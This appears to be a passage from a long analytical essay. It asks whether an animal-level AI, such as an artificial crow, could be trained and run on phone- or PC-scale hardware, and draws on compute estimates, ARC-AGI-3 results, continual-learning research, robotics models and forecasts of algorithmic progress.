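In a 2020 draft report on when transformative AI might arrive, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated the compute of evolution by adding up the computation in animals' nervous systems from the first neurons to the first humans. Her total was about 10⁴¹ FLOP, 200 trillion times the estimate for training Grok 4. Spread over a billion years, it averages about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s for all the nervous systems on Earth, which equals the computation of 700 billion squirrels, using the middle estimate for a squirrel's brain.

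The training claim would be hopeless if an artificial crow required anything like 10⁴¹ FLOP. But that figure estimates the compute needed to search without knowing what to look for, and using what a search has found can take vastly less compute than the search itself. Similarly, opening a safe might take years by trying every combination but only seconds for someone who knows the right one.

Natural selection is an especially wasteful way to search. A squirrel's brain performs about 10²⁰ FLOP in a year, but nearly everything the squirrel learns is lost when it dies. It affects the next generation's genes only through how many young it raises. Random mutation then changes those genes with no information about which changes would help. By contrast, gradient descent, the method that trains artificial networks, calculates which way to change each parameter to reduce the error.

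Shuvaev and colleagues' loop used 500 rounds of 10,000 images, or 5 million in total, to find a compact genome for recognising digits. That is only about four times the roughly 1.2 million images used to train an ordinary network on the same task, though the search also took computation to adjust the small network. It needed so few images partly because each round passed the trained connections back to the genome, which real animals cannot do.

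Cotra's figure is not a strict upper limit either, because it leaves out the computation needed to simulate a world for the animals to live in, and because evolution on Earth may have been lucky. But someone who knew what a crow's genome contributes to its brain could write it down without performing any of the 10⁴¹ operations.

### Getting the inheritance without the search

So an artificial crow could train on little compute only if someone first obtained a substitute for what a real crow inherits. One way is to work out what that inheritance contains and build it in, as Byrnes hopes to do. Engineers have already done this on a small scale. The design of convolutional networks came partly from studies of the visual system, and AXIOM's designers built the concept of an object into it. Both reduced the compute needed for learning, but neither provides nearly as much as a crow inherits.

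Another way is to copy a brain. A copy of an adult squirrel's brain would include what that squirrel had learned, so it would need almost no training. But people spent 33 person-years correcting the first complete map of a fly's brain, according to Mineault. At the same rate per neuron, correcting a squirrel's map would take about 100,000 person-years. Software is reducing that work, and The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon Systems wants to emulate a mouse's 70 million neurons within two years. A map alone would probably not be enough, since even the fly models needed guesses about how strong each synapse is, and a mammal stores much more of what it knows in those strengths than a fly does.

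The remaining option is to search more efficiently than evolution did. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes work by Stöckl, Lang and Maass in which an evolutionary algorithm adjusted only the probabilities of connections between neuron types. This left far fewer numbers to search, and the resulting networks of spiking neurons could control movement without training.

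Searching for a good learner would take more compute, because each candidate has to run long enough to show how well it learns. If one test took as much compute as training DreamerV3 to find diamonds, at most 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a million tests would take up to 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about half the estimated training compute of Grok 4. The search would need a data centre, but it would only have to succeed once. If the result were as compact as a genome, anyone could download it to a phone and train an artificial crow from it.

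## What a small system would need in order to generalise

An artificial crow that someone trained on a phone would still meet trees, tools and weather that its designers had never tested. To cope with them as an animal does, it would have to generalise, which means performing well in situations that differ from those it learned in. A small system would need to meet four conditions:

- It adapts quickly to new situations, without vast training beforehand.
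- It keeps learning, without losing old skills or the ability to pick up new ones.
- It improves without becoming very large.
- It has goals that lead it to explore usefully.

### Fast adaptation after enormous practice

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, or AdA, which adapts to unfamiliar tasks about as quickly as people do. AdA learned in XLand 2.0, a program that generates three-dimensional worlds and games. Some tasks have hidden rules that the agent has to discover by experimenting. For example, two objects might turn into a third when they touch. The agent gets a reward only when it meets the game's goal.

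AdA tries each task several times. The program resets the world between tries but keeps the agent's memory, so a discovery from the first try can help in the second. The parameters stay fixed throughout, so all the adaptation happens in the memory, which a transformer processes at every step, much as an LLM processes the text so far. Reinforcement learning had earlier adjusted the parameters across a huge number of tasks, until the network made good use of its memory. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn.

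On new tasks, AdA improved over a handful of tries about as fast as human players did. But its practice tasks came from a pool of billions, and an automatic curriculum kept choosing ones at the edge of its ability. AdA also adapted better with a larger network, a longer memory and a richer set of training tasks. Its speed came from the vast training that a small system is supposed to do without.

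One could treat that practice as AdA's equivalent of evolution, much as Karpathy treats pretraining. With about half a billion parameters and ten decisions a second, the trained agent would need roughly 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, less than the low estimate for a squirrel. But AdA loses what it discovers in one task when the next begins, whereas the squirrels still remembered how to solve the lever box after 22 months.

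### Games that nobody explains

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a test of the same ability made up of simple video games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions and has to work out what counts as winning. Nothing moves until the player acts, so reflexes don't matter. The test covers learning from few trials, dealing with new objects and solving problems that take several steps, but not remembering what was learned for a long time or controlling a body.

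The score depends on how many actions the player needs:

score for a level = (h / a)²

Here h is the number of actions a fairly efficient person took and a is the number the machine took. If the person needed 10 and the machine 20, the machine gets 25%. If the machine needed 100, the formula would give it 1%, but it would actually get nothing, because the official test stops a model after five times the human number. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, reports that ten people tried each game and that a game qualified if at least two of them finished every level. So the foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that everyone can.

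Small agents without language did well in an early contest. In the summer of 2025, teams wrote programs to play three hidden games, each with 8 to 10 levels. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* lists StochasticGoose, from the research group Tufa Labs, as the winner. StochasticGoose completed 18 levels and scored 12.58%, using a convolutional network that learned during play which actions would change the picture. The runner-up, Blind Squirrel, completed 13 levels and scored 6.71%. It built a map of the states it had reached and the actions that led from one to another.

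*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a program that did much the same without any training:

1. It divides the picture into coloured pieces and picks out those most likely to be buttons.
2. It records every state it reaches and every action it has tried there.
3. It takes the shortest known route to a state with a promising action still untried.

This solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels in six games, far more than the LLM-based agents of the time. But the contest allowed up to 96,000 actions per game, while a person may need fewer than five actions for an easy level and about 50 for a hard one. With that many actions, an agent can search a game almost exhaustively. A crow trying to crack one nut on a busy road cannot make that many attempts. The 2026 rules were meant to discourage this kind of search.

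By the following summer, language models led this contest too. According to ARC Prize, the three best open entries at the end of June 2026 all used freely available LLMs that can also process images, with 27 to 31 billion parameters. Tufa Labs came first again, this time with a model that writes and runs short Python programs to investigate the game. The team found that its hand-designed tools made the model worse and that most of the gains came from better base models. Such a model is small by current standards. At one byte per parameter, 27 billion parameters take up slightly more memory than an RTX 4090 has, and at 50 tokens per second the model needs about 2.7 × 10¹² FLOP/s, which is within the range for a squirrel. But its developers still had to train it on a vast amount of text. ARC Prize planned to announce the contest's final results on December 4, 2026.

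The largest LLMs started close to zero and improved very quickly:

| Model | Date | How the test ran | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | Official test | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Official test | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | OpenAI's own set-up | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Official test | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Standard harness | 62.7% |
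| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

In the official test, the harness (the software that passes the game to the model and the model's actions back to the game) discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised it when it grew too long. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) shows that the same model, with the same parameters, then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. (The title claims a tripling, but the scores of 7.8% and 38.3% differ by a factor of nearly five, so they may not cover the same games.) As with AdA, fast adaptation depended on the system remembering what it had already tried.

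GPT-6 Astra's two scores differ for a similar reason. The Standard harness carries forward notes the model chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The model turned each game into logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves.

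That weakens the case for a non-linguistic AI, at least for problems like these. The games contain no words, yet the systems that play them best learned mainly from words, and Astra describes its observations in an invented notation. Its run on the Standard harness cost about $26,000 for 55 games, or roughly $475 per game. All of these models had vast prior training, so none of them shows that fast adaptation is possible without it.

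### New skills that erase old ones

AdA and the LLMs hold what they have just discovered in memory, without changing their weights. Sutton wants a machine to learn continually, so that new information, as he told Patel, "just goes into the weights". An artificial squirrel could then remember something for years without keeping an ever-growing record of its experiences. But a neural network that learns this way runs into two separate problems.

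Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old skills when a network trains on a new task. A network stores a skill across many parameters, and each parameter usually serves several skills. Training on the new task moves every parameter in whatever direction reduces the error on that task. The calculation doesn't include error on the old task, so the old skill can disappear after a little training.

One remedy is to mix stored examples of the old task into the new training, which takes memory and repeated computation. Another, called elastic weight consolidation, makes important parameters harder to move. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues introduced it in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2017). Their method minimises

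loss = error on the new task + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

In this formula, θᵢ is the current value of a parameter and θᵢ* is its value after the old task. Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on that parameter, and λ sets the strength of the protection. A parameter that the old task doesn't depend on can change freely. But as the network learns more tasks, more of its parameters matter to at least one of them, and a small network has few spare parameters.

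Loss of plasticity is the gradual loss of the ability to learn anything new. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues demonstrated it in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024). They trained a network on a long sequence of small tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of photograph apart, such as photographs of two kinds of animal. The network carried its parameters over from each task to the next. In an earlier version of the study, its accuracy fell from 89% on an early pair to 77% on the 2,000th, even though practice should have made it better at learning. A network with no hidden layers would reach about the same 77%.

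Over thousands of tasks, many of the network's units stop responding to anything, and others come to duplicate each other. A freshly made network doesn't have this problem, because its random starting values give it a wide variety of units. The remedy, which Dohare and colleagues call continual backpropagation, keeps supplying some of that variety:

1. For each unit, the program keeps a running average of its output multiplied by the strength of its outgoing connections. A low value means that the unit contributes little.
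2. Every so often, it picks a mature unit with one of the lowest values.
3. It gives that unit new random incoming connections and sets the outgoing ones to zero, so that the change does not disturb what the network already does.

With this addition, the network kept learning well through thousands of tasks. The method also helped a simulated four-legged robot keep walking as the friction of the ground changed. It takes little extra computation, which matters for small hardware. But it addresses lost plasticity rather than forgetting, since the photograph experiment tested each network only on its current pair.

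Elsayed and Mahmood tried to address both problems with one method in *Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2024). It makes small changes to the useful parts of a network and larger, partly random changes to the rest. With Vasan, they showed in *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (2024) that an agent can learn from each moment once and then discard it. Their agents learned simulated robot control and Atari games about as efficiently as some standard methods that store past experience. Learning this way is close to how Sutton describes an animal's life, and it suits a device with little memory. The agents still learned one task at a time, so a system that runs for years, learns hundreds of skills and keeps them remains to be built.

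### How much size a robot needs

V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's former group at Meta released in 2025, is a good test of whether a modest network can learn about the physical world from video. It works like LeWorldModel but on a larger scale. The program hides parts of a video, and the network predicts a list of numbers that describes each missing part instead of redrawing it. The largest version has about a billion parameters.

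*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a network trained on more than a million hours of internet video. The researchers then froze this network and trained a second one, with about 300 million parameters, to predict the effects of a robot arm's movements, using only 62 hours of robot recordings. The paper reports that the system could then control arms in places that were not in its training data, without further training there. It always reached the right position. It grasped a cup in 65% of tests but a box in only 25%, and it moved a cup to a new place in 80% and a box in 65%.

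People had to give the system pictures of the goal, and of intermediate stages for the longer tasks. Planning took about 16 seconds per action on a graphics card, far too slow for a squirrel on a bending branch. The system also recognises actions in video better than it predicts them. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that the system identified the movement in a short clip 77.3% of the time. Its five best guesses about what a cook would do next included the right action 39.7% of the time.

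A million hours is a great deal of experience, but the training takes far less compute than an LLM's. A rough estimate, assuming that the network sees all the video once at four pictures per second, goes like this:

1. A million hours are 3.6 × 10⁹ seconds, or 1.4 × 10¹⁰ pictures.
2. The network cuts each pair of pictures into 256 patches, for a total of about 1.8 × 10¹² patches.
3. At six FLOP per parameter per patch, a billion parameters take about 1.1 × 10²² FLOP.

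On the middle estimate, this equals about 80 years of computation by a squirrel's brain. It is roughly 1/45,000 of the estimate for Grok 4, and a single current chip at full speed could complete the computation in about four months. A squirrel that is awake for half the day would take some 230 years to see as much. LeCun's approach therefore requires far more visual input than any animal gets, but it does not require a large data centre.

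Enlarging V-JEPA 2 from 300 million to a billion parameters modestly raised its average accuracy on a set of recognition tests, by about 1.5 percentage points. Training it on more varied video raised the average by about one point.

### Why robots start from language models

Most leading robot programs of 2025 and 2026 nevertheless start from a vision-language model, an LLM also trained on pictures. They include Physical Intelligence's π0.5, Nvidia's GR00T and Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics. The developers then train the model on robot recordings so that it outputs movements. Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The figure appears to be the company's own, and sorting parts on a production line requires less generalisation than most of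 what a crow does.

Robot recordings are scarce, but the web holds billions of captioned pictures. A robot that has handled only 50 objects will probably not recognise a 51st, whereas a vision-language model has been trained on pictures of almost every kind of object and can also follow instructions. Google DeepMind tested the benefit of web training in RT-2, a robot program from 2023. A version with 5 billion parameters that learned from robot data alone succeeded in about 9% of tests with unfamiliar objects and surroundings. The same network scored about 44% when it started from web training, and a version with 55 billion parameters scored 63%.

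These are a company's results on its own robot. The experiment removed web training on pictures and words at the same time, so it is unclear which of them helped. Physical Intelligence's comparison for π0 has a similar flaw, because the small version, with 470 million parameters, lacked both the size and the web training of the full model.

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, a 2024 study by Lin, Hu and colleagues at Tsinghua University, gives better evidence about generalising without language. They trained robots to pour water, place a computer mouse and do other household jobs. The robots' vision network, DINOv2, had learned from pictures without captions. Success in new places rose with the number of different rooms and objects in the training data, following a power law, which means that each doubling removes about the same fraction of the remaining error.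 Extra demonstrations in the same room soon stopped helping. Four people collected enough data in one afternoon for the robots to succeed about 90% of the time at two tasks in unfamiliar rooms with unfamiliar objects.

A larger vision network improved the results, but a larger network for producing movements didn't. The robots therefore generalised well within a task using modestly sized networks and no language, as long as the vision network had already been trained broadly. Each task needed its own demonstrations and its own network.

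Even robots built on language models may use language less than their designers intend. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested several of them on simulated tasks, changing one feature at a time. Some models' success rates fell from 95% to below 30% after modest changes to the camera's position or the robot's starting position. Rewording the instructions made little difference, and further tests showed that the models tended to ignore the instructions altogether. They had apparently learned to recognise each task from the scene. A model of any size can score well on familiar tasks without being able to generalise.

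A design that fits the problem can also replace size, if the range of problems is narrow. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports that a 75-million-parameter network scored 76% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles after about four hours on one graphics card, but only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2.

### What the system should want

The robots above didn't choose their tasks, whereas animals have innate drives that make them act without being given a goal. Hunger makes food rewarding, and pain makes an injury worth avoiding. The value of food and of avoiding injury depends on the state of the body, so a nut is worth less to a squirrel that has just eaten. Other drives, such as a squirrel's urge to bury nuts, prepare an animal for later needs.

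Sutton told Patel that the reward in his theory is arbitrary. For a chess program it is winning the game, and for a squirrel it may have to do with getting nuts. He said that animals in general seek pleasure and avoid pain. He would also add a reward for understanding the environment better. The designer still has to choose the rewards, because the theory explains how a learner uses them but not what they should be.

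Designers have made these decisions in different ways. DreamerV3 earned a point for each item on the way to a diamond, so its designers had already specified which intermediate steps were worth taking. V-JEPA 2 needs pictures of the goal. AdA received no curiosity bonus, but it had several tries at each task, which made it worthwhile to spend the first one experimenting. Even in ARC-AGI-3, where the model has to find out what winning involves, its instructions include "Your goal is to win".

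The obvious way to make a machine explore is to reward it for being surprised:

reward = prediction error

Suppose an artificial crow's reward is its prediction error. When it finds a latch, its error in predicting the latch's movement starts at 5. As it practises, the error falls to 3, then 1, then 0, and the crow stops returning to the latch, as it should. But if it finds a screen that shows random pictures, the error and the reward both stay at 5. Burda, Edwards and colleagues put such a screen in a simulated maze for their *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018). Agents that could change the channel learned to reach the goal far more slowly.

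Sutton's wording suggests a different reward, which researchers such as Jürgen Schmidhuber have long studied:

reward = error before learning − error after learning

The crow now gets rewards of 2, 2 and 1 from the latch as its predictions improve, and no reward from the random screen, which it never gets better at predicting. This is a more sensible drive, but improvement is hard to measure in a noisy world, where an error can fall by chance. The drive also treats all knowledge alike, so a crow that learned to predict ripples in a puddle would get as much reward as one that learned to use a stick. In a real crow, inherited interests in food, holes and sticks presumably steer curiosity towards things useful to crows.

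Poorly chosen drives can do more harm than too little computation, which may have happened with the simulated chicks that were rewarded for novelty. A drive may take only a few lines of code to write, but finding the right set for a machine that has to look after itself in a forest could take a lot of trial and error.

### Does training itself produce generalisation?

Sutton argues that something more basic is missing, because nothing in gradient descent favours solutions that work on new problems as well as on the problems used in training. He told Patel that when a network does generalise well, it is because researchers tried different designs until they found one that did. He regards catastrophic forgetting as an example of the same failure, since training on one thing harms everything else.

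A network can fit its training data perfectly and still generalise wrongly. For example, a network with two parameters might predict w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and in every training example x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and the right answer is 2. Any pair of parameters that adds up to 2 fits perfectly. Gradient descent starting from zero changes both equally and ends at w₁ = w₂ = 1. If only x₁ matters, the correct values are w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0, so the trained network will predict 1 instead of 2 when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0.

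So gradient descent does tend towards certain solutions, which Sutton's statement omits. In this example, it reaches the one with the smallest parameters. Mathematicians have proved that it behaves this way for simple linear models, and similar tendencies may partly explain why large networks generalise as well as they do. But the solution it reaches is not always the right one, and no one could have detected the mistake from the training examples.

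Patel replied that LLMs generalise more widely than they used to. Earlier systems could hardly do basic mathematics, while newer ones solve Olympiad problems that require many techniques. He added that coding agents, which once wrote sloppy programs, increasingly choose designs that engineers like, even though many designs would work. Broader data would also improve generalisation in the two-parameter example, where a single training example with x₂ = 0 would rule out the wrong answer.

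Sutton doesn't count this as generalisation. If only one solution fits all the data, he said, finding it is the only way to solve the problem. He also thinks LLMs are poor evidence because nobody outside the companies that build them knows what was in their training data. This second objection is more serious. The first makes little difference to a user, since a system that has found the right rule works on new cases, however it got there.

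ARC-AGI-3 was meant to test whether AI systems can generalise, using hidden games unlike the public ones, and scores have still risen from under 1% to 62.7%. But developers have known the format since 2025 and could train on similar games of their own. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that this happened with its older puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3, given a puzzle as bare numbers, correctly named the colours that ARC puzzles assign to those numbers without being told the code.

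A private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning gives similar evidence. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Ning's games than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on games of that type, although his test can't show what data Anthropic used. The result comes from one benchmark and a model older than GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't prove that Astra's higher score has the same cause.

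Broad data has clearly produced useful generalisation. The robots that learned in many rooms are a cleaner example than the LLMs, because the researchers knew exactly what their demonstrations contained. But broad training in a data centre would support only the claim that an artificial crow can run on small hardware, not the claim that it can be trained there. To train on small hardware, it would need a learning method that picks the right solution when its few experiences fit many, and Sutton says that the field has no method that is good at this.

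## Forecasts of human-level AI on small hardware

Some forecasters expect that someone will find the learning method Sutton says is missing, and that it would lead to AI far more capable than a crow. They argue that because brains are so efficient, a human-level AI could run on a home computer, and perhaps learn on one too. This claim is much stronger than the one about crows, so someone could reject it and still think that a crow's abilities would fit on a phone.

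### A crow designed for science

In 2018 Paul Christiano suggested that cheap AIs "at the level of crows" could do a significant part of people's intellectual work. He also thought it conceivable that a mind only as smart as a crow would beat people at science and engineering if it were designed for them. Byrnes quotes the remark in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. Christiano added that we are very uncertain how hard science is.

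He based the idea on chess, where a program smaller than an insect's brain can beat anyone, even though the game seems to demand all of a player's intelligence. People may be similarly bad at science for the size of their brains, because they did not evolve to do it.

The chess program has few parameters, but running it can take a lot of compute. A 50-million-parameter network of the usual kind applies its parameters at each of the board's 64 squares, so evaluating one position takes about 6 × 10⁹ FLOP. DeepMind's AlphaZero evaluated tens of thousands of positions per second. At that rate, a network of this size would use more than 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, well above the middle estimate for a crow's brain. Simpler programs running on an ordinary phone beat the best human players, so Christiano is still right that superhuman chess can take little compute.

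The inference from chess to science is weaker. The rules of chess are fixed and known, a computer can play a practice game in seconds, and the final position shows who won. AlphaZero learned from tens of millions of games against itself. A scientist has to discover the rules, and many experiments cannot be hurried, such as testing whether squirrels remember a puzzle after 22 months. Mathematics is closer to chess, because a computer can check a formal proof. A small mind designed for science might still need a great deal of experience, even if it needed little computation to think.

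Christiano's suggestion about intellectual work has held up better, at least for the compute needed to run a model. Generating one stream of text with Ergo takes about as much arithmetic as some estimates for a crow's brain, and LLMs now do a lot of programming. But they learned to program from a vast amount of human writing, and their training took far more compute than any estimate of what a crow's brain uses in a lifetime.

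### One gaming PC

In January 2023, Byrnes gave a 75% chance that a gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 card could run an AGI at human speed, and an 85% chance that a gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run one at a fifth of human speed or faster. Both forecasts assume that people already know how to build an AGI and have spent about three years making it efficient, so neither is a forecast of when AGI will exist.

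He starts from his upper limit of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a human brain, which is roughly what the card can do. He doubts that evolution filled the brain with fine-tuned detail that programmers could never reproduce, and thinks a small team could find the important settings by trial and error. He does not expect machines to waste much less computation than brains do. Leaving out jobs such as smell would save perhaps half the computation.

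Other forecasts differ enormously. Yudkowsky has said that a superintelligence could probably run a human-equivalent mind on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. Byrnes doubts this, partly because such a chip could not even process live video. When Byrnes wrote, the median forecast of 108 people on the forecasting website Metaculus was that an AGI would need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s five years after AGI was first demonstrated. That would take about 3,600 RTX 4090 graphics cards and is three times the top of Carlsmith's range for a human brain.

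Byrnes says the Metaculus figure is at least 3,000 times too high. He suspects that the forecasters assumed no important improvements in algorithms. Their question also required less of the AI than his does, so an oversized LLM might meet its criteria by brute force. Only one forecaster, Anthony Aguirre, had posted a specific argument for such a high number. He thought biology would probably have come close to Landauer's limit on energy efficiency. Byrnes replies that a nerve fibre uses energy just to carry a signal from one place to another, which involves no calculation. The Metaculus median is weak evidence because it has so little reasoning behind it, but Byrnes's 75% is also one person's judgement.

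He lists the ways he could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more, starting with the likeliest:

1. Researchers build an AGI without discovering one of the principles that save the brain computation, and make up for it with more hardware.
2. There is a problem that he, or everyone, has failed to think of.
3. His argument about memory is mistaken, and an AGI needs 10 to 100 terabytes.
4. Researchers find a needlessly complicated algorithm in which one small part does all the work.

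Jacob Cannell's objections about memory led Byrnes to lower his probabilities a little before publishing. Cannell later quantified those objections in a comment on the essay. Cortical connections are sparse, so he estimated that an ordinary chip that treats them as a full grid would process about ten possible synapses for every real one. Updating every possible synapse 100 times a second would take 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Even if the chip skipped the missing connections, fetching one byte for each of 10¹⁴ operations per second would take the memory bandwidth of 100 RTX 4090 cards. If Cannell is right, the hardware would be too much for a home but a tiny fraction of a large data centre.

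Byrnes stood by his forecasts when he revised the essay in 2024. He doesn't claim that the machine would use as little energy as a brain, and doesn't think it needs to. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a computer that used 1,000 times a brain's 20 watts would cost about $2 an hour to run, which is less than the minimum wage where he lives.

### Training it too

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes extends the claim to training. He guesses that roughly one consumer graphics card could train a human-level AI from random initialization, with a thousandth of the compute that LLMs used in 2022. His reference point is GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so this AI would need about 2 × 10²² FLOP.

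A training total of 2 × 10²² FLOP is plausible when compared with the brain. At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a person's brain performs about 6 × 10²² FLOP in 20 years, and Byrnes thinks good software would need much less. But an RTX 4090 would take nearly eight years to reach that training total at the speed Byrnes gives for it. He says that training on a single card might take "many months", which implies either a faster card or a smaller total. He expects researchers to use about ten Nvidia H100 chips instead and finish in a couple of weeks. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, ten chips would need 23 days to perform 2 × 10²² FLOP.

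Cannell estimates about 2 × 10²² operations for a raven growing to maturity, as many as Byrnes allows for a human-level mind. These estimates are too loose to show whether training needs one card or a thousand. If Byrnes is right about people, though, training an artificial crow would be easy. His method gives a little under 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s for a crow, or about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP over three years, which an RTX 4090 could perform in about four weeks.

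The missing ingredient is the learning algorithm, which Byrnes guesses that people will find in 5 to 25 years.

### Objections to Byrnes

One objection is that if such a powerful method existed, somebody would already have found it. Byrnes concedes that profitable technologies rarely appear in a sudden leap that could have happened many years earlier, but he lists exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. He also points out that mathematicians have not proved the Riemann hypothesis despite a million-dollar prize, and that a proof might still be short. These examples make a late discovery believable, and his best evidence, the brain, shows that such an algorithm exists, but neither is a reason to expect someone to find it soon.

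Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a more specific objection in the comments. He expects researchers to find inefficient versions of a new method before efficient ones, so human-level AI would change the world before it reached small hardware. He thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody would use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

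Byrnes answers that half of a brain-like algorithm would do nothing that LLMs can't already do, so few people would notice it. He thinks that once such an algorithm did something impressive, it would be only 0 to 30 person-years of work away from superintelligence. Another commenter counters that evolution works in small steps, so each part of the brain's algorithm must have been useful when it appeared. The small systems built so far give the commenter's view some support. DreamerV3 can carry out tasks that take many steps and AXIOM learns fairly quickly, although neither comes close to doing everything an animal does.

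Others object that LLMs will reach superintelligence before any rival design matters. Byrnes flatly disagrees but says he won't argue the point, because we will find out soon. His example of something current AI could not do was writing a business plan, founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars in annual revenue, all without human help.

Results from 2026 strengthen this objection. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, driven by models that reason before answering. In 2023 Byrnes said that people's main advantage over AI was working out how to do unfamiliar tasks. ARC-AGI-3 tests this ability, and LLM scores on it rose from almost zero to 62.7% within six months, perhaps partly through training on similar games.

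In a February 2026 interview, Byrnes said he supposed LLMs could do more than he would have guessed beforehand. He also stopped saying that they would "plateau", since they can keep getting better at some things without ever matching people at others. He had not yet installed a coding agent himself, but his interviewer mentioned tests by the research group METR in which agents were completing tasks that take people many hours, perhaps as many as 14.

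But Byrnes still expects a different kind of AI to go further than LLMs. He argued that LLMs keep new discoveries in a limited stretch of text, whereas people absorb what they learn and build on it for years. He imagined millions of LLMs sealed in a box for thousands of years without new training data, and predicted that they would not invent new fields of knowledge as humanity did. Nobody can run that experiment, and tests lasting several hours are little evidence of how it would turn out. But those tests do make it harder to assume that LLMs will never be able to do most human work. If LLMs reached that point before the kind of AI he expects, Byrnes could still be right about hardware, but his forecast would matter less.

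A related objection is that LLMs will discover the new method themselves. Byrnes expects LLMs to help researchers, as earlier software has, but not to make the discovery. He isn't sure he would care if they did, because many researchers already work on the dangers of LLMs and he wants to discuss what happens after the new method is found. The objection isn't evidence against human-level AI on small hardware, which might come sooner if LLMs are good at research.

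### How long would a gap of 100,000 last?

Training Grok 4 would take 100,000 current chips about 58 days. If better methods reached the same result with 100,000 times less compute, one chip could do it in the same time. People usually call such savings algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the term a bit of a misnomer, because the savings also come from better data.

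If the compute needed falls by a factor r every year, the gap closes in

years = 5 / log₁₀ r

Published estimates differ on how fast the compute needed for a given level of LLM performance falls. Epoch AI has estimated that it halves about every eight months, a factor of nearly 3 a year. In 2025, Dario Amodei guessed a factor of 4 a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates 60 or 16, depending on how one averages the trends. It forecasts about 20 for the next year, with an 80% chance that the factor lies between 2 and 200.

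| Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | Years to close a gap of 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 8.3 |
| 6 (an assumed middle value) | 6.4 |
| 16 | 4.2 |
| 60 | 2.8 |

These forecasts don't predict when an artificial crow will arrive, because MIRI's rates describe catching up to a level that an earlier model has already reached. Developers who are catching up can train a small model on a larger one's answers or prepare it for well-known tests. No system has yet met the animal yardstick with any amount of compute, so developers of an artificial crow have no earlier model to catch up with.

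Much of the measured progress also depends on scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, examined an estimate that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In small experiments, the important innovations they tested accounted for less than a factor of 10 of that gain. They attribute less than another factor of 10 to innovations they did not test.

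Most of the rest comes from improvements that save a larger share of compute in larger training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains the largest, the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older type of network. A transformer needed about 6 times less compute than an LSTM in training runs of around 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 28 times less at 10¹⁷. The advantage kept growing as developers built larger models, even when the algorithm did not change.

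Forethought reports a 21,400-fold efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025 for the largest training runs, but only a 155-fold gain for runs held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. At the slower pace, closing a 100,000-fold gap would take about 18 years. That estimate is optimistic because nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from one change, the switch to transformers. LeWorldModel's training took at most a few times 10¹⁸ FLOP, so small non-linguistic systems are near the scale where algorithmic innovations helped least.

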